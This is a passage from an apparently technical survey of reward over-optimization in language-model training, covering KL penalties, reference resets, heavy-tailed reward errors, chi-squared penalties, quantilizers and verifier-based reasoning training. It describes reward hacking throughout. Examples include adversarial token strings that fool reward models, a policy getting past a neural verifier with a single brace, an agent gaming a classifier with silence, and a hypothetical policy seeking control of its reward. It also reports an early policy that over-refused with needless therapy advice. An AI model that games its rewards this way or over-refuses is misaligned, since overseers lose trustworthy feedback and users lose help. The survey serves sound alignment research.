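| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

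Resetting the reference helped three of the models by 8 to 16 points and made no real difference for the fourth. Pythia 1B with resets beat the 2.8B model with a fixed reference. In DPO, resets changed win rates by less than 2 points in either direction.

This is surprising, because in theory resets are just a roundabout way of weakening the penalty. If the first stage of training reaches its optimum, the policy is

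$$\pi_1(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The second stage uses $\pi_1$ as its reference, so it multiplies by the same factor again:

$$\pi_2(y) \propto \pi_1(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{2r(y)/\beta}$$

After $k$ stages the exponent is $kr(y)/\beta$, the same as at the optimum for a single run with coefficient $\beta/k$. In the earlier three-response example, ten stages at $\beta = 1$ would end at the optimum for $\beta = 0.1$, where the policy produces the exploit more than 99.99% of the time.

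Ackermann and colleagues checked this prediction by comparing a run with resets at $\beta = 0.3$ to a run with a fixed reference at $\beta = 0.06$. The two should have the same target after five stages, since 0.3/5 is 0.06. Around that point, the proxy rewards were similar, but the gold reward was significantly higher with resets.

The algebra applies only if training reaches the optimum of each stage. Real runs stop short of the optimum and can take different routes towards it. Two policies can also earn the same proxy reward in different ways, one by writing better summaries and the other by exploiting the reward model more. In the experiment, the two runs produced different policies even though they had the same theoretical optimum and similar proxy rewards.

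Ackermann and colleagues think resets work as an indirect form of gradient regularization. In each stage, the gradient grew as the reward climbed, then shrank once the reward leveled off. The reward model's error on the policy's current responses shrank with the gradient, so the next stage began where the proxy was more accurate. This fits their finding that longer stages generally gave a higher gold reward at a given KL distance, although they also took many more steps.

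They also tested whether resets help only because the penalty weakens over time. Keeping the original reference and dividing $\beta$ by the stage number gives the same sequence of targets as resetting. This schedule did notably better than a fixed $\beta$, but not as well as resets. They suggest that resets keep the policy close to the good region it found in the previous stage, while a weaker penalty towards the original reference lets it leave that region.

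Gao's law offers a different reason to train in stages. Suppose trainers collect new labels and fit a new reward model before each of $k$ stages, and each stage covers a distance of $d/k$. If the constants stay the same and the distances add up, the total gold reward is

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d + b\ln k)$$

Covering the same distance in $k$ stages adds $bd\ln k$ to the gold reward of a single run. At the distance where a single run peaks, four stages would give 2.4 times as much gold reward. Gao and colleagues note that the formula must break down when $k$ gets too large, since it would otherwise imply unlimited improvement. Ackermann's runs with resets used the same reward model throughout, so new labels can't explain their gains.

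Resets were less successful outside summarization. On AlpacaFarm, the set of general instructions, they scored half a point higher than a fixed reference for the 0.5B model but 3.6 points lower for the 3B model. In the three repetitions of the 1.5B experiment, resets scored lower in two, by 2.8 and 0.5 points, and 3.9 points higher in the other, which used the most accurate of the three reward models. The summarization results show that the choice of penalty can change the true reward at a given KL distance, contrary to what Gao's sweep might suggest. However, this required a moving reference and happened only on some tasks.

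### Stopping early without seeing the true reward

Ackermann and colleagues stopped every run early, with or without the KL penalty, and the penalty still improved results on AlpacaFarm by 4 to 9 points. This suggests that the penalty does more than stop a run sooner. If it only changed where a run stopped along the same curve, the best checkpoint of an unpenalized run should have been about as good.

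But Ackermann et al. didn't compare the runs at equal KL distance, so this isn't a direct test of Gao's result. They also tried several values of $\beta$ and kept the best, which gave the penalized method more chances to do well. It may matter more that clipping limited how far each update moved the policy in Gao's PPO runs but had no effect in Ackermann's. An explicit penalty may add little when clipping is already slowing the policy down, and more when nothing else is, though neither group tested this.

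Even if early stopping and the penalty led to equally good policies, trainers would still have to know when to stop. In Gao's experiments, they could tell from the gold model, but a real project has no gold model, and the proxy reward keeps rising past the peak. Without a penalty, $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. If the gold reward peaks at step 1,000, the law for reinforcement learning implies that about 7% of the gain is lost by step 1,400, 39% by step 2,000, and all of it by step 2,700.

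A strong enough penalty makes the policy settle at some distance from the reference policy, so the exact stopping time matters less. But choosing $\beta$, like choosing when to stop, requires knowing where the peak is, because a value that is too small lets the policy settle beyond it. Gao found that two policy sizes peaked at almost the same distance, which suggests that trainers could find the peak with a small policy and human ratings, then use that distance to choose $\beta$ or the stopping time for a larger policy trained against the same reward model.

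The most direct approach is to have people rate checkpoints during training. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare snapshots of the policy, but they describe this as slow and expensive. They also tried a cheaper check, in which they split their preference data in half, fitted a separate reward model to each half, trained the policy against one and scored it with the other. The two scores agreed closely at first, then the second fell below the first, a sign that the policy had begun to exploit the first model. The gap appeared at higher rewards, and larger reward models were more robust. Like an ensemble, the check misses any mistake that both models share. If labelers tend to favor long answers, for instance, both halves of the data will contain that bias.

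Stopping is easy to automate when there is a usable evaluation score. *EvalStop* (2026) describes a system for shared computing clusters that ends a training job after its evaluation score has fallen a set number of times in a row. The system keeps the best checkpoint, saved before the decline began, and frees the processors for other jobs. Requiring several falls in a row helps prevent one noisy measurement from ending the job. But the system depends entirely on the evaluation score, which may never fall if the policy can exploit it too.

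A more cautious rule stops while improvement is still certain. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested such a rule in small simulated environments, where the researchers could calculate the true reward. The rule prevented over-optimization in every case, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward, which is when trainers need the rule least.

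A single stopping time also has to suit every kind of prompt. Bai and colleagues trained one policy to be helpful and harmless, and found that it learned harmlessness much faster, since refusing to answer is often enough for a high score. Many of their early policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything sensitive, such as advising people to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had over-optimized for harmlessness while still under-optimizing for helpfulness. Stopping sooner would have reduced the needless advice but left the policy less helpful, and raising a single KL coefficient for all prompts would have had much the same effect.

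## What a small KL distance can and cannot guarantee

Trainers often take a small KL divergence as a sign that little can have gone wrong. For some rewards a theorem supports this. Suppose the reward is sub-Gaussian under the reference policy, which means that extreme values are at least as rare as in a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* proves that every policy then satisfies

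$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)}$$

This is the square-root upper bound that Bai and colleagues conjectured. Applied to $-r$, the same inequality limits how far the average reward can fall. Any reward between 0 and 1 has a $\sigma$ of at most 1/2, so its average can't move by more than $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$ in either direction. At 0.02 nats that limit is 0.1. At 2 nats it is 1, the whole range of the reward, so the bound rules nothing out at 2 nats or more, including the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues aimed for.

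Beyond such short distances, or when rewards can take extreme values, the outcome depends on things that KL divergence doesn't measure.

### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies can gain any amount of proxy reward at a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. A distribution is heavy-tailed, like that of financial returns, if the chance of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential as the value rises.

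The proof builds such a policy. Choose a high threshold $t$ and raise the chance of scoring above it to $10/t$, keeping the relative probabilities of responses on each side of the threshold unchanged. These responses all score more than $t$, so they add at least about 10 to the average. If the reference policy exceeds the threshold with probability $p_t$, the KL divergence is roughly

$$\frac{10}{t}\,\ln\frac{10/t}{p_t}$$

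The table compares a power-law tail, $p_t = 1/t^3$, with an exponential one, $p_t = e^{-t}$.

| Threshold | New chance of exceeding it | KL with a power-law tail (nats) | KL with an exponential tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 10.0 |

In every row the average proxy reward rises by about 15 with the power-law tail and about 10 with the exponential one. With the exponential tail, $\ln(1/p_t)$ equals $t$, which cancels the $t$ in the denominator, so making the exploit rarer and more extreme does not reduce the KL divergence. Any policy that gains 10 has a KL divergence of at least 7.6 nats. With the power-law tail, $\ln(1/p_t)$ is only $3\ln t$, so the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as $t$ grows. Replacing the 10 in the policy's construction with a million would raise the average by more than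 a million, and the KL divergence would still shrink towards zero.

The policy in the last row behaves like the reference all but one time in a million. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average under this policy barely changes, so the whole gain in measured reward is error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The name can mislead, because optimization here doesn't improve average quality but doesn't make it collapse either. It could collapse if the true reward had a heavy negative tail, since the same construction would then make the average loss arbitrarily large with almost no KL divergence.

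A heavy-tailed proxy also undermines the penalized objective, because $Z$ in the formula for the optimal policy is infinite at every $\beta$. The result then depends on the training dynamics. Kwa and colleagues think that the reward and the divergence would more likely both grow without limit, which leaves room for real improvement. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. A policy trained this way can raise its proxy reward by improving its ordinary answers, exploiting the reward more often, or making each exploit more extreme. Once exploits supply most of the proxy reward, better answers add little to it, so Kwa and colleagues expect, but do not prove, that training will use the allowed KL divergence for exploits.

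### Light-tailed errors and independence

With light-tailed errors the conclusion reverses, provided that the error is independent of the true reward. (The theorem as printed leaves out independence, but the paper's discussion says that it is needed.) Let $v$ be a response's true reward and $u$ the error, so that the proxy reward is $v + u$. The optimal policy multiplies the response's probability by

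$$\exp\left(\frac{v+u}{\beta}\right) = \exp\left(\frac{v}{\beta}\right)\exp\left(\frac{u}{\beta}\right)$$

When $v$ and $u$ are independent under the reference policy, the distribution of true reward shifts exactly as if the policy had been trained on the true reward alone. If the true reward has no upper limit, and the tails are thin enough for an optimal policy to exist at every $\beta$, the average true reward grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero.

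For example, suppose that under the reference policy the true reward is normal with variance 1 and the error is normal with variance 4. At $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal policy is 10 nats from the reference and has gained 10 points of proxy reward, of which 2 are real. At $\beta = 0.25$, it is 40 nats away and has gained 20 points, of which 4 are real. Here, four-fifths of the gain in proxy reward is error, but loosening the penalty always increases the true reward.

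Independence is a strong assumption, and without it a proxy can fail even if it is right on average at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward is normal with variance 1. The error is normal with variance 4 for responses whose true reward lies between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. A system accepts only responses whose proxy reward is above some threshold. As the threshold rises, nearly all the accepted responses are mediocre ones with large errors, because excellent responses are rarer than large errors on mediocre ones. The paper gives the limiting true reward as 0, but it is actually 1, because selection still favors the best of the mediocre responses. Stricter selection can't raise the true reward above 1.

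The same threshold model shows that catastrophic Goodhart isn't unique to KL. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true reward back to its starting value.

### Tests on two reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to find out which case applies in practice. One was based on Pythia 1.4B and the other was Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, then used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts written by the chat model Llama 2 7B. Pythia's scores on random text and Starling's scores on Llama's text looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous. The researchers give more weight to the Llama results because a chat model is a more realistic reference policy than random tokens.

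Sampling gives little information about the far tail, so the paper also reports a search for high-scoring token sequences, using an existing algorithm for breaking safety training. The best sequence found scored 2.2377, against an average of 0.3329 for Llama's own text, and had a log probability of about −1,340 under Llama. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would be 13.35 nats from Llama. Its average reward would rise by 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329), or 0.019. The paper prints a gain of 0.02571, which comes from adding the two scores instead of subtracting them. Either gain is tiny for such a large KL distance. At the same distance, a policy could produce only the best one in 630,000 of Llama's responses.

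The search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and a light-tailed total score suggests, but doesn't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. If these results are typical, though, catastrophic Goodhart doesn't explain the over-optimization that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues instead suspect that the errors aren't independent of true quality, because responses with large errors may have features that people dislike. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training with imperfect reward models succeeds.

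According to Kwa and colleagues, bounding the reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. A pass/fail verifier is already bounded. Any reward model that scores texts of limited length is technically bounded too, but if its highest scores are large enough, it can behave like a heavy-tailed one at every KL distance that matters in practice. Bounding can also introduce an error. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

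### Coverage

Bounded rewards still leave the dependence problem, where a reward model is accurate on text that the reference policy often writes and wrong elsewhere. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL divergence is too weak to protect against such errors. They measure exposure with the coverage coefficient, the average ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference's:

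$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

The ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's, averaged over the policy's responses, equals 1 when the policies match. A high value means the policy often writes responses that the reference covers poorly. Subtracting 1 gives the chi-squared divergence, which some papers halve. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, which shrinks large ratios so that they add less to the average.

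Suppose training moves 10% of the probability onto a response that had a one-in-a-million chance under the reference policy. The KL divergence is 0.1 × ln(100,000) + 0.9 × ln(0.9), or about 1.1 nats. The coverage coefficient is 0.1 × 100,000 + 0.9 × 0.9, or about 10,000.

This matters because, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a reward model's average error on the policy's responses is at most $\sqrt{C}$ times its root-mean-square error on the reference's. Suppose the reward model's only mistake is to overrate the one-in-a-million response by 50 points. The root-mean-square error on the reference's responses is only 0.05 points, which almost any test would miss. The average error on the policy's responses is 5 points, a hundred times as large, even though the KL divergence is only 1.1 nats.

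The coverage coefficient also distinguishes the heavy-tailed cases above. In the power-law column, it rises from 100,000 to a billion as the KL divergence shrinks from 0.15 nats to 0.00003. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces KL with Rényi divergence, a family of distances with an adjustable order. Order 1 is KL, order 2 is the logarithm of the coverage coefficient, and higher orders give more weight to large probability ratios. The paper proves that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence of any order above 1 keeps the reward gain finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. For order 2, a simple version follows from Cauchy–Schwarz: the average reward is at most $\sqrt{C}$ times the root-mean-square reward under the reference. In the power-law example, a policy with a coverage coefficient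 of 100 can therefore average at most 17. In the paper's experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with token sequences that attack the reward model, higher orders kept proxy and gold rewards in better agreement than KL did.

### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang and colleagues turn the coverage argument into a training method, chi-squared preference optimization, which changes one line of DPO by replacing the logarithm of the probability ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm. This corresponds to penalizing chi-squared and KL divergence together. The chi-squared part protects against errors in poorly covered regions, while the KL part keeps every probability above zero, which the derivation requires.

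If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the optimal policy under a KL penalty can increase a response's probability by a factor of up to about $e^{R/\beta}$. The combined penalty limits this factor to about $1 + R/\beta$. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the limits are about 22,000 and 11.

In an example from the paper, the reference policy gives a safe response worth 0.5 with probability 1/2, two rare responses with probability 1 in 2,000 each, and otherwise a poor response worth 0. One rare response is worth 1 and the other 0, but if neither appears in the preference data, the learner has no data to distinguish them. If it mistakes one for the other, then at $\beta = 0.05$ the optimal policy under a KL penalty gives the worthless rare response 96% of the time. Its true reward is 0.02, far below the reference's 0.25. Under the combined penalty, the optimal policy gives the safe response more than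 99% of the time, for a true reward of about 0.50.

Raising $\beta$ to 0.2 would mostly fix the KL version, which would then give the safe response 91% of the time. Huang and colleagues need a more elaborate example to show that a KL penalty can fail at every $\beta$.

Their main theorem compares the trained policy $\hat\pi$ with any other policy $\pi^\star$. With a suitable $\beta$ and $n$ preference pairs, the true rewards satisfy, up to a constant factor,

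$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^\star}\,\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $C^{\pi^\star}$ is the coverage coefficient of $\pi^\star$, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the network could represent, $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails, and $V$ is the range of rewards those policies imply. The trained policy is therefore nearly as good as any policy the reference covers well. Earlier guarantees for DPO depended on the worst-covered policy the network could represent.

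The theorem assumes that people's choices follow a single underlying score, that the network can represent the optimal policy, and that the responses being compared came from the reference policy. If preferences can be circular (A over B, B over C, and C over A), no algorithm can have a guarantee that depends only on how well the reference covers the target policy. The number of comparisons needed also grows with $e^{4R}$, which is about 500 million when rewards span 5 points. Huang and colleagues point out that all comparable results share this exponential factor.

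When a reward model is used in reinforcement learning, a chi-squared guarantee is useful only for policies that stay within a few nats of the reference over a whole response. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so the coverage coefficient $C$ is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$. At 10 nats, $C$ is at least 22,000, and the Cauchy–Schwarz bound allows the reward model's error to grow by a factor of at least 148. Policies at the distances common in published runs therefore can't have a small chi-squared divergence, whichever penalty was used in training.

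Training on samples adds further errors. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives a bound with separate terms for the limited number of prompts and responses, the drop in the reward model's accuracy as the policy moves, and the common practice of capping extreme log-ratios when estimating the penalty.

Huang and colleagues compared their method with DPO on the Reddit summarization task. They trained Pythia 1B with three random seeds per setting, and GPT-4o judged win rates against a baseline.

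| β | Passes over the data | Chi-squared preference optimization | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

With the usual DPO settings (first row), the difference between the methods is smaller than the variation between seeds. The new method's advantage is that bad settings hurt it much less. At the same $\beta$, it also stayed much closer to the reference in KL divergence. Part of its advantage may therefore come from a stronger restraint, which DPO could get from a larger $\beta$. The experiment doesn't compare the two methods at equal KL distance.

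### Correlated proxies

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) also arrives at chi-squared divergence, starting from a definition of reward hacking. Designers usually choose a proxy because it tracks the true reward in ordinary behavior, so the paper requires the two to be positively correlated on the reference policy's behavior. Hacking occurs when a policy trained on such a proxy gets less true reward than the reference policy.

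Let $\kappa$ be the correlation, and let $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ be the policy's gains over the reference, each measured in standard deviations of that reward under the reference. The main theorem is

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{1}{\kappa}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-\kappa^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

To prove it, Laidlaw and colleagues subtract $\kappa$ times the standardized true reward from the standardized proxy. Under the reference, the remainder has mean zero and variance $1-\kappa^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its average under the new policy can't exceed $\sqrt{(1-\kappa^2)\chi^2}$. Any proxy gain beyond that amount must come from a gain in true reward.

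In the earlier example with a good answer, a weak answer and a rare exploit, the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of 0.97 under the reference policy, because the exploit is too rare to lower it much. The table applies the theorem to that example's optimal policies.

| β | KL (nats) | Chi-squared | Guaranteed change in true reward | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.30 | at least +0.19 | +0.21 |
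| 0.5 | 0.61 | 8.0 | at least +0.21 | +0.22 |
| 0.3 | 3.71 | 363 | at least −0.73 | −0.72 |
| 0.1 | 6.91 | 999 | at least −1.52 | −1.50 |

Between the second and third rows, KL grows sixfold while chi-squared grows 45-fold, and the guarantee turns negative just as the real damage begins. A designer who knew the correlation could have stopped in time without measuring the new policy's true reward.

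A related identity explains why such a high correlation isn't enough by itself. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that the change in true reward at the KL optimum equals the covariance, under the reference, between the true reward and $\exp(r/\beta)/Z$. The exponential magnifies high proxy scores, so as $\beta$ falls, a few rare responses come to dominate the covariance. At $\beta = 0.3$ the covariance is −0.72, so true reward falls even though the correlation between the two rewards is 0.97.

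The theorem covers both chatbots and agents that act over many steps. For an agent, the divergence compares how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there, whereas the usual penalty compares only the actions they choose in each state. For example, in a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy that gives slightly too little insulin at every step stays close to the reference in its actions, but the patient's glucose eventually goes far outside the healthy range. When a chatbot's whole response counts as one action, the two comparisons are the same.

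Laidlaw and colleagues tested these penalties in five settings:

- In the traffic simulation, the proxy is average speed, and unpenalized cars learned to block the on-ramps so that highway traffic could move freely.
- In the pandemic simulation, the proxy leaves out the political cost of lockdowns.
- In the insulin simulation, the proxy puts the cost of insulin ahead of health.
- In a grid world, a robot that should water tomatoes also earns proxy reward for standing where all the tomatoes look watered.
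- In the language-model experiment, a small reward model is the proxy and a larger one supplies the true reward.

The table gives the median true reward over five seeds, where higher is better.

| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
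| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |

All four penalties prevented the worst failures. In the insulin task, comparing states as well as actions accounted for nearly all the improvement, while replacing KL with chi-squared added little. Only the tomato task shows a large benefit from chi-squared. For the language model, chi-squared's advantage of 0.13 is within the variation between seeds. Each method's result also uses the penalty strength that scored best on the true reward, a choice trainers normally can't make.

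In some environments, the theorem's lower bound can't rise above zero even though some policy would improve both rewards. A trainer who maximized the bound there would avoid hacking but might gain nothing. The theorem also doesn't cover actions that the reference policy never takes.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the policy against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. This gives a sharper bound:

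$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ge \kappa\,\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{1-\kappa^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \Delta_{\text{proxy}}^2}$$

In the three-response example, it equals the actual change in every row. With three responses, only two reward functions have the required mean, variance and correlation, and the true one is the worse of the two for these policies.

Liu and colleagues also found that the earlier method undertrained the network it uses to estimate the divergence, which learns to tell the two policies' behavior apart. As a result, policies still visited states that the reference never reaches. Training the network longer reduced this and improved worst-case performance without any change to the objective. On the same five settings, the new method had higher worst-case rewards and similar true rewards. The worst-case improvement is unsurprising, since the new method optimizes for the worst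 case. The user must still supply a correlation, and the values chosen by search ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin.

### When the reference is an imitation

So far we have assumed that the reference policy behaves acceptably. In practice, it is a model trained to imitate people. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that keeping a policy close to such a model doesn't keep it close to the people the model imitates.

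KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so a policy can be close to a model that is close to a person, yet far from the person. Suppose a person would never take a certain action, and a model imitating that person gives it a probability of 1%. The divergence of the person from the model, which imitation training minimizes, is only 0.01 nats. A policy that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the person. Reinforcement learning can then raise the action's probability from 1% to 50% with a divergence of 1.6 nats from the model.

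A better imitator would not necessarily solve this, because the main theorem of Cohen and colleagues applies to an ideal one, Solomonoff induction. This Bayesian predictor considers every computable hypothesis and gives less weight to longer ones, with a program of $L$ bits starting at weight $2^{-L}$. Each hypothesis about how the person behaves has a variant in which the person behaves the same way until some new event occurs, then pursues reward. The variant takes $\Delta$ extra bits to specify the event, the reward function and a short search program, so its weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times that of the original. Both make the same predictions until the event occurs, so no amount of earlier data can separate them.

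A policy that waits for the event and then pursues near-maximal reward has a total KL divergence from this imitator of at most about $\Delta$ bits, or 0.69$\Delta$ nats, however long it continues. More training data helps only because more of the simple events that hadn't yet happened occur in it. As the data grows, the complexity of the simplest event that still hasn't happened increases more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

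Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model without chat training. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a 256-token conversation, while the original Mixtral played the student. The agent received more reward when a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies as positive. They capped the agent's KL divergence from Mixtral over the whole conversation at 10 or 20 nats.

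With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent playing the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5, apparently more than the agent could reliably get by talking. The first few silences used most of the KL budget. After that, Mixtral also predicted more silence, so continuing added almost no KL. With 10 nats, the agent did the same only part of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the untrained model's teaching to the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons, and to the 10-nat agent's in 85%.

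Under the 20-nat budget, the share of empty replies rose in longer conversations, even though the KL divergence per token fell. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise trainers to watch the total KL divergence instead of the average per token.

The experiment supports part of the theory by showing that a policy can redirect an imitative model into a simple pattern that people would rarely follow, with only a small KL divergence. It doesn't show that the policies with the highest reward are simple in general, as the researchers acknowledge. The ideal predictor is also impossible to compute, though Cohen and colleagues answer that if ideal reasoning has this flaw, better approximations to it deserve suspicion. The theorem shows that a dangerous policy exists, but not that training would find it. The size of $\Delta$ matters too. If describing the event, the reward and the search took 1,000 bits,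 the switch could add up to 693 nats of KL divergence, while Bai and colleagues' runs typically stayed within 100 nats. Switching to silence requires much less divergence than switching to a plan to seize control of the reward.

One proposal is a more cautious imitator, which keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three hypotheses assign an action 5%, 1% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help. As long as the true hypothesis is in the set, the policy's divergence from this imitator is at least its divergence from the person, so limiting its divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from the person. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a large model.

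### Limiting the probability ratio

Jessica Taylor's quantilizers, proposed in 2016, directly limit the ratio between a response's new probability and its probability under the reference. A 1% quantilizer ranks the reference's possible responses by proxy reward and samples from the top 1%, keeping their relative probabilities, so no response becomes more than 100 times as likely as under the reference. The expected harm is therefore at most 100 times the reference's, even if nobody knows which responses are harmful or how the proxy misjudges them. Unlike the results above, this bound requires no assumption about tails, independence or correlation.

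A 1% quantilizer has a KL distance of $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats, from the reference and a coverage coefficient of 100. The next table shows how common a one-in-a-million response could become if trainers capped only the KL distance or only the coverage coefficient at these values.

| Limit | Highest possible probability of the response |
|---|---|
| KL divergence of 4.6 nats | 38% |
| Coverage coefficient of 100 | 1% |
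| Probability ratio of 100 | 0.01% |

Best-of-n sampling has a similar property, since it can't make any response more than $n$ times as likely. This may be a reason to prefer it when rare failures matter more than average quality.

The protection a ratio limit gives still depends on the reference. If the reference flatters the user 10% of the time, a hundredfold limit allows the policy to do so every time. The limit also has to apply to the policy's whole sequence of actions. If an agent takes ten actions, each with its own hundredfold limit, the sequence can become $100^{10}$ times as likely as it was under the reference.

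## Whether clipping alone is enough

A cap on the probability ratio would restrain a policy more tightly than the usual KL penalty does, but many developers have chosen less restraint. Since early 2025, recipes for training reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer, have often dropped the penalty towards the reference policy and kept only clipping, which limits change from the old policy. The resulting models perform well, but few of the published successes test whether clipping alone prevents reward exploitation. Such a test requires runs in which clipping was active and the policy could have exploited the reward.

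### The argument for dropping the penalty

*DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, left out the KL penalty and became a template for later training recipes. It argues that the penalty is unnecessary because a model that learns long reasoning "can diverge significantly from the initial model". The team trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model, on competition math and raised its accuracy on the AIME 2024 contest from near zero to 50%. DeepSeek had reached 47% from the same base model with twice as many training steps.

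How far does such training have to move? *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives a lower bound. If the reference policy finds a correct solution once in $N$ tries, a policy that finds it with probability $\eta$ has a KL divergence from the reference of at least about

$$\eta \ln N - H(\eta), \qquad H(\eta) = -\eta\ln\eta - (1-\eta)\ln(1-\eta)$$

For a one-in-1,000 solution and a target of 90%, this gives 5.9 nats. A penalty with $\beta = 0.1$ would subtract 0.59 for that distance, while the average reward would rise by about 0.9 if a correct answer has a reward of 1. The penalized objective would still increase, and by the Bayesian formula the optimal policy would give the solution 96% of the time. The need to learn rare solutions therefore doesn't rule out a moderate penalty. *Mining or Synthesis?* uses the bound to warn that learning from very rare solutions can make training unstable.

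The case against the penalty is stronger for long responses, because small differences from the reference add up. If a policy differs from the reference by an average of 0.01 nats per token, a 10,000-token response accumulates 100 nats. At $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is 10 points, far more than the reward for a correct answer. At $\beta = 0.001$ it is 0.1. So the argument in DAPO works against a strong penalty on long reasoning, but it has much less force against a weak one.

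*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives two more reasons to drop the penalty. The first is that replacing the reward model with a rule-based verifier has the effect of "eliminating the concerns of distributional shift", because the rule is the same for any text. The second is that dropping the penalty saves the memory and computation the reference model needs. For a 32-billion-parameter model, a frozen copy takes about 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, and it has to process every response the policy writes.

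The argument about distribution shift depends on the verifier being a fixed, accurate rule. Because programs often misread formulas, the DAPO team rewrote their problems so that every answer is an integer. If the original answer was $(a+\sqrt{b})/c$, the new question asked for $a+b+c$. But many verifiers are neural networks. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes one with 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned on about 20,000 examples of checking answers. During reinforcement learning, the policy learned to get past this verifier with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of meaningless text. Accuracy fell and training eventually collapsed. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) points out that feedback from a learned verifier may cause the distribution shift that makes the verifier unreliable, which is the same problem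 that reward models have.

### Who omits the penalty and who keeps it

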